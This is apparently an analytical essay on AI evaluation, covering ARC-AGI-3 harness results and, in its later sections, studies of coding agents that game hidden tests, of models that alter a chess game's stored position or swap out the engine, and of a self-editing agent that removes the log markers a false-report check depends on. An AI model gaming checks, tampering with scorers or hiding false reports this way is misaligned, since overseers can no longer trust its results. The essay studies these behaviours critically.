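The result is weaker evidence that Sol was better than its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games and Anthropic's from the official leaderboard.

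François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he would exclude harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Letting each company use its own settings makes the comparison between models less equal, but he finds this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

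This rule excludes the Duke harness, even though searching past moves with code is a general technique. It would presumably also exclude an agent that had revised its own harness on the public games, as agents do in SelfImprove-Bench, even though no person wrote the changes. Chollet's rule depends on where a feature came from. Only a test on unfamiliar games can show whether the feature helps on them.

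### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. With the *Standard* harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the company's own memory features, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games from September 2026:

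| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two columns, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same 55 hidden games, so the 37.2-point difference between them is not a generalisation gap. The columns differ in the agent's memory. Astra with the Standard harness failed on games that it could solve when it kept more of its earlier findings in memory.

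Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, so with the same harness it could score at most 0.1 points higher on the public ones. There is therefore no sign that it relied on knowledge of particular public games. Training on many similar games could still have helped it, and a test in the same format can't rule that out. ARC Prize points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and clear goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

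Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard harness result of 62.7%. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to retain, most of the improvement there must come from keeping a fuller record of the game. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

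Comparisons with earlier models are easily misleading if they ignore the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure comes from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's comes from the standard set-up. Astra's 62.7% is the better figure to compare with Sol's, and it is still a very large improvement.

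In separate runs, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code while playing. In a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against the screen. An agent playing a hidden game this way still tunes its code to that one game, but it has to do so during the scored attempt, when every experiment in the game uses up actions.

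### The results of December 2026

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%, so the ranking of the companies depends on the harness.

The Kaggle competition tests something different, because its entries are purpose-built for ARC-AGI-3, run without internet access and have limited computing power. Tufa Labs, whose StochasticGoose had won the preview contest, came first of 4,923 teams with 72.56%. The margins in a Fields Model Initiative press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), imply scores of 71.16% for the initiative's own entry, in second place, and 59.30% for NVIDIA's,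 in third. On 55 games, the winner's lead of 1.40 points is worth less than one game, so it is weak evidence that the winning entry is better than the runner-up.

The entrants had prepared for this type of game but had never seen the games that decided the prize, so the 72.56% is evidence that preparation for a format can carry over to new games within it. The score is not comparable with the 12.58% of 2025, which came from three different games and an earlier scoring rule. A generalisation gap cannot be calculated either, because the reports of the final results give no public-game scores for the same entries.

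There is some evidence that public scores misled entrants. ARC Prize mentions an interim prize winner who found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. That entry's best run used ARC Prize's template with all the author's added components switched off.

Fox and colleagues won the competition's best-paper prize with an approach similar to the Duke harness. The model gets a complete history of what it saw and did, which it searches with code. ARC Prize had predicted in the spring that the most general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models.

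### Held-out levels of a game whose rules are known

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules of each game. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a program written for one game also works on other levels of that game. It tests this with 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3.

Each game has 6 to 12 levels and ten *renderings*, which keep the rules but change how the game looks. A rendering may use other shapes and colours or turn the whole board. Lehmann held back five of the ten renderings and about half of the levels, always including the last. The experiment then went as follows:

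1. A language model, called the writer, received the game's source code. Lehmann had removed the data for the held-out levels and renderings, along with any code that could solve the game.
2. The writer also saw the opening screens of the remaining levels, and the prompt warned it to expect other renderings.
3. It wrote a Python program that played the game without further help from the language model.
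4. It could revise the program up to three times. Before each revision it received its results on the shown levels and up to three detailed reports of failures.
5. Lehmann tested the final program on the held-out levels in all ten renderings. Some attempts began from the normal start and others after a few random moves.

The four strongest writers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced programs that solved 97% to 100% of these attempts, and 85% to 97% without any revision. Stored routes could not have achieved this, since replaying the solution to the most similar shown level solved only 2.5%. The programs also worked with new colours, because they used rules such as treating the most common colour as the background and recognising objects by shape.

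In another part of the study, the writers had to set the weights of a small neural network directly, without training it. Lehmann compared these networks with trained ones of the same design. The table gives the share of attempts each kind solved.

| How the network got its weights | Shown levels and renderings | Shown levels, new renderings | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, with revisions | 80% | 78% | 56% |
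| Trained to imitate a perfect solver | 95% | 13% | 11% |
| Trained to imitate the writers' Python programs | 92% | 15% | 10% |
| Trained by trial and error (PPO) | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Trained to imitate a perfect solver on all levels and renderings | 94% | 94% | 90% |

The network that imitated a perfect solver did better than Astra's on the shown levels and far worse everywhere else. Its generalisation gap was 84 points, and it failed even when only the appearance changed. The network was not too small, since the last row shows that it could play the held-out levels after training on them. The network in the third row learned from Python programs that solved over 99% of the held-out levels, but copying their moves on a few levels did not teach it the rules behind them.

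Astra's written weights performed almost as well on new renderings, but less well on new levels. They succeeded in 61% of attempts on held-out levels that lay between shown ones and 40% on the final level. A test that held out only middle levels would therefore have overstated how well the weights handled new levels.

Lehmann warns that this comparison reflects differences in information more than in methods. The programs' writers read the rules, while the trained networks saw only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and whatever followed from them. The Python results also come from agents that know the rules. These results show that a program written from the rules can work on levels its writer never saw, but they don't show that an agent would find the rules by tuning on a few levels. In the large Atari experiment, by contrast, Weng forbade Codex to read the source code.

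The revisions, which also provide a check on selection bias, raised the four writers' scores for written weights by 11 to 21 points on held-out levels. Writing three networks without revision and keeping the best one on the shown levels produced 45% to 70% of the same improvement. Choosing by score on the shown levels helped here because the networks differed greatly in real skill.

Lehmann repeated the tests on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, again holding back about half the levels. The four writers' Python programs succeeded in 43% to 75% of attempts, compared with 97% to 100% on the unpublished games. The public games may well have been in the writers' training data, but they are also harder, which evidently outweighed any advantage from familiarity.

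## Agents that raise the score without doing the task better

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI used hidden tests for ordinary programming, much as Lehmann used hidden levels for games. Before they built SpecBench, they counted how often an agent's visible score rose while its hidden score did not, and published the results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

### Gains that disappeared on hidden tests

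The study uses two collections of tasks, neither of which involves playing games. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, such as scheduling and packing. It is unrelated to the Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari software also called the ALE. In KernelBench, the agent must speed up *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one step of a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor.

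| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks used | 43 | 10 |
| Visible score | Speed of the kernel on its own | Results on a limited set of test cases |
| Hidden score | Speed of training a whole model that contains the kernel | Results on the full set of hidden test cases |
| Visible gain without hidden gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

The researchers tested three language models on every task, using a plain search and four versions with self-criticism. They ran each combination three times, for 100 steps per run. In the plain search, the rate of specification gaming on KernelBench was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On ALE-Bench the order was reversed, with 55.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 43.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. The ALE-Bench rates are rough because they come from ten problems, but they give no reason to think that one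 model is generally more prone to gaming than another.

On KernelBench, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper's abstract calls this the percentage of reward hacking, while its results section describes it as the gap between success on the visible task and success on the hidden one. If it is the gap, that would help explain why it is well below the overall rate of 73.8%, since tasks that improved only on the hidden score would reduce it.

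Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits. But a longer search also gives more tasks time to show a visible gain, and only those tasks can count as reward hacking. The reward hacking rate can therefore rise even if the share of visible gains that fail the hidden test stays the same. If that share were 64% throughout, and the proportion of tasks with a visible gain grew from 41% after 10 steps to 90% after 100, the rate would rise from 26% to 58%. Measuring the share of gains that fail at each step would help decide between the two explanations.

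### What the hacking rate counts

The researchers label an optimisation as reward hacking if the visible score improves but the hidden score doesn't, or if the hidden test fails to run. Some of these cases are clear exploits. For example, a kernel can run faster by skipping calculations that training depends on, or by working only for a narrow range of input sizes.

The same rule can count a real improvement as reward hacking. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of a model's training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training time then falls by only 1%. If timing errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the measured training speed will be no better than before about one time in six, and the study would then label the improvement as reward hacking. It would give the same label to a kernel that only seemed faster because of a lucky timing.

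On ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues equate reward hacking with overfitting to the visible cases. Selection bias probably contributes too, since each search keeps the best of many programs. A game program tuned on a few seeds is in a similar situation, because the hidden games are new instances of the same problem. The 46.8% is therefore a reason to suspect that many visible gains in such a tuning loop may be worthless, but it is not an estimate of how often agents exploit faulty scoring.

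### What SpecBench changed

SpecBench, published in May 2026, uses 30 complete programs, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. Its hidden tests only combine features that the visible tests check separately, and a reference program passes both sets. A program that meets the written specification should therefore have the same pass rate on both, whereas a faster kernel in the earlier study could fail the hidden test just because it did too little of the work. SpecBench also reports the difference between the two pass rates instead of a yes-or-no label, so a small shortfall no longer counts the same as a total failure.

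Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The largest gap was 21 points when the task's reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, but gaps reached 100 points when it had more than 25,000. Program size is still a poor predictor of the gap in any single run (the fitted trend has an R² of 0.21).

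The "compiler" that looked up known test inputs in a table shows how a search can discard a better program. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search compared only visible scores, so it chose the lookup table.

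Such exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not in combination. In one SQL database task, a typical program could join tables and could group rows, but could not group by a column from a joined table. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate reward hacking, although it contributes to the reward hacking gap.

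If the agent fails only because the visible tests never include combinations, showing it tests that do should help. When the agent could see such tests, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement there amounts to roughly three tests. These mixed results suggest that some of the gap arises because the programs are hard to write, whatever tests the agent can see.

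The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Its developers had never tuned it on SpecBench, so it cannot have been fitted to the visible tests. They had instead used a well-known suite of valid C programs, and almost all of the gap comes from *invalid* programs that the compiler should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it is better described as an untested requirement. The 83.3% may also overstate the compiler's ability, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the suite its developers had used.

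### A perfect score with the requested part missing

Even a good hidden test may not check whether the agent delivered what its users asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library. Testing such a library requires a demonstration page that uses it. In six runs the agents had no access to the 222 tests, and in 12 they could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read the test code.

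Agents without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had put some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused.

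Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, switching off the library's code for resizing columns left all 29 resizing tests passing. In another run with the same perfect score, doing so made 12 of them fail. The researchers don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests measured what they were meant to. But it fits Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition of specification gaming, since the agents passed the tests without producing the library.

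The same technique would help check a game program. If the score stays the same after someone disables the code that reads the screen, the program is probably replaying stored moves.

### Self-criticism and independent judges

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce reward hacking through *retrospection*, in which the agent reviews its own work. At certain points the agent saw earlier versions of its work, the changes between them and their scores, and had to judge whether it was exploiting the test. If it thought so, its later prompts included a warning about this. The scoring did not change. The table shows the share of optimisations with a visible gain but no hidden gain, averaged over the three models.

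| When the agent reviews its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two schedules lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points, but one of them raised it by about 21 points on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, so these results are not a good basis for choosing a schedule. The results probably differ between the benchmarks because a reviewer can notice that a kernel skips a necessary calculation, but may find nothing suspicious in a scheduling program whose constants happen to suit the visible cases.

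An independent judge may detect cheating better than an agent that reviews itself. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could easily cheat by copying expected answers into their programs or editing the tests. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem, watched for edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished code. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

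Hidden tests did not reliably detect specification gaming. Across three commercial agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In seven cases the agent had cheated, in three it had used a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem, and in four it had made an honest attempt that was too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs with faulty rules of thumb passed every test, including the hidden ones. Some agents also copied answers into their programs and still failed the visible tests, so checking only successful programs would have missed these cases.

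On problems with clear instructions, the best judges made no errors. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to a language-model judge. However, only 12 of the 308 programs used to compare the judges were confirmed cases, and nobody checked all the unflagged programs. The hidden tests were also a random sample of each problem's existing tests. SpecBench's hidden tests, which combine features, might have caught more.

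The researchers expect judging to be harder for larger programs with more complex aims, and cite another study in which judges did much worse on such code. A judge may also recognise a table of stored moves in a game program, but it can't easily tell how many games the program would win on new seeds. Measuring that requires a hidden test in which the program plays those games.

### Less reward hacking in self-improved agents

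Longer tuning doesn't always make reward hacking more common. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, also from Weco AI, describe a system called AIDE² that rewrites the code of a research agent. The research agent's job is itself to improve other programs. The loop works as follows:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
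2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. It sees a visible score for each attempt and hands in one solution per task.
3. The system scores those solutions on hidden data and averages the results into a grade.
4. If the grade is higher than that of the current best version, the new version replaces it.

The research agent never sees the hidden scores that determine whether its new code is kept. In an eight-day run, the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible scores, so selecting by visible scores would have favoured them.

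The researchers measured reward hacking on kernels, a type of task that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Each agent sped up kernels in isolation, and the researchers then put those kernels into the training loops of three kinds of neural network. They made 38 comparisons, each pairing a kernel with a training loop, and averaged each over three runs.

| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
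| Starting version | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85, the final one | 32% |
| Weco's own agent, developed by people over two years | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the pairs are independent, but they may not be, because one kernel can appear in several pairs. The final version's advantage over the human-engineered agent is only three pairs.

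These rates are not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier study. Here the agents had 20 steps instead of 100, and a kernel counted as reward hacking only if it was more than 2% faster in isolation and then either crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup there. This rule excludes tiny gains, but if the timing covered the whole training loop, it could still count a legitimate kernel as reward hacking when that kernel does only a small part of the work.

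Srikanth and colleagues say they cannot tell from the rates which rewrites caused the decline. They suggest new safeguards in the final version may be responsible. One is a standing instruction to prefer solutions that generalise, because hidden data will decide the score. Another was meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the test runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The final version also searches differently and uses much shorter prompts. The rate would also fall if later versions found fewer kernels with a visible speedup, since only those can count towards it.

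In one change in the final version, the agent added code to stop a scoring script from failing every test case in a task whenever a single case crashed. The researchers welcome this as a repair and note that the agent did not exploit the fault. But the agent's code could therefore affect its own scoring, and the same access could have allowed a harmful change.

### Changing the chess game instead of winning it

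The most direct way to raise a score without playing better is to alter the game or the scorer. The neural network that exploited the Q\*bert bug had only the game's normal controls, but a coding agent can often edit files and run other programs, which gives it more ways to interfere with both.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this with chess. They told language models to win as Black against a "powerful chess engine" by submitting moves through a script. The prompt also told the models to look around. The engine was Stockfish, which is far too strong for these models, and they could access the files that stored the game.

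Some models gave up on normal play and tried to change the recorded position, replace the opponent with a weaker one, or get their moves from a second copy of Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview made such an attempt in 36% of 123 runs, and its later model o3 did so in 88%. o3 never won a game fairly with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no observed attempts until the prompt was changed to stress that the engine was exceptionally strong.

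Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried to tamper with the game. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards. But these models also failed more often to operate the test environment, and an agent that cannot submit moves properly is less likely to tamper successfully.

The wording of the prompt also affected o3's behaviour. Removing the word "powerful" made o3 less likely to interfere, but did not stop it. Removing the invitation to look around unexpectedly doubled how often o3 used a second copy of Stockfish.

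Rewriting the board is hard to defend on the grounds that nobody told the models to play fairly, because a person who asks for a win at chess plainly wants a game of chess. In one run, a model reasoned that there were "no explicit restrictions against modifying files". Winning by rewriting the board is specification gaming even under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition, since the engine's resignation is incorrect feedback about who played better. Borrowing moves from another copy of the engine is less clear-cut. Those moves are legal, the model submits them as instructed, and the prompt doesn't require the model to think of them itself.

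Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their set-up was needlessly complicated. The language-model judges that classified the runs disagreed in up to a quarter of cases, so the researchers checked all the reasoning models' runs by hand. Because they used only one task, their rates don't measure how common this behaviour is elsewhere.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, make the same criticism of the chess test, calling it a toy setting. They built eight other settings, including a coding task with one incorrect test and a sales job with an unreachable quota. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Either explicitly telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness or letting it abandon the task reduced the rate of gaming substantially,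 but not to zero.

Their results also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises reasoning and receives rewards for good results, is a cause of gaming. They compared four pairs of models from before and after this training, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because before this training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The chess models and most of those in the later study date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are not a guide to current systems.

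### A self-editing agent that disabled a check

The chess models interfered with a game they were playing. When a loop rewrites an agent's own code, such interference can become part of the agent and pass to the versions built from it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a case in the system of the same name, which repeatedly edits a coding agent and tests the new versions.

The researchers wanted to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. They wrote a check that compared its reports with a log of actual tool use, and used the result as the score to improve. The log relied on special markers, which the agent was instructed not to change.

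In a run of 150 rounds, version 96 made some real progress on the false reports. Its ancestors had improved the logging to detect these reports better. Version 114 got a high score by removing the markers that the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect false reports, whether or not the agent still made them.

This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code while the agent edited itself. They found that such exploits were more frequent when the agent could see that code, so hiding it seems to help, but it was not enough here because the check depended on a log that the agent controlled. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such exploits occur. But a game-playing agent that edits its own harness and keeps its own record of wins could raise its score in the same way.

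### Reading a game's source code

Huang and Xiao's study of agents that write game programs provides a milder case. The instructions discouraged agents from reading the source code of the roguelike, the dungeon game that the researchers wrote for the study, but agents read it in 30 of 292 trials, or about 10%. Those trials showed no statistical advantage in the final exam.

An agent that reads the source code learns the rules without changing them. Its program must still play 80 games on hidden seeds after the agent has finished, so the agent has no record of the score to alter. The agents could also learn most of these rules by playing, which may be why reading the source code helped so little.

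A small advantage could still have gone unnoticed. If the scores of comparable trials have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference in mean score between the 30 trials and the other 262 has a standard error of about 4 points, so an advantage of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 30 trials broke an instruction, but without evidence of higher scores they are not a case of successful specification gaming.
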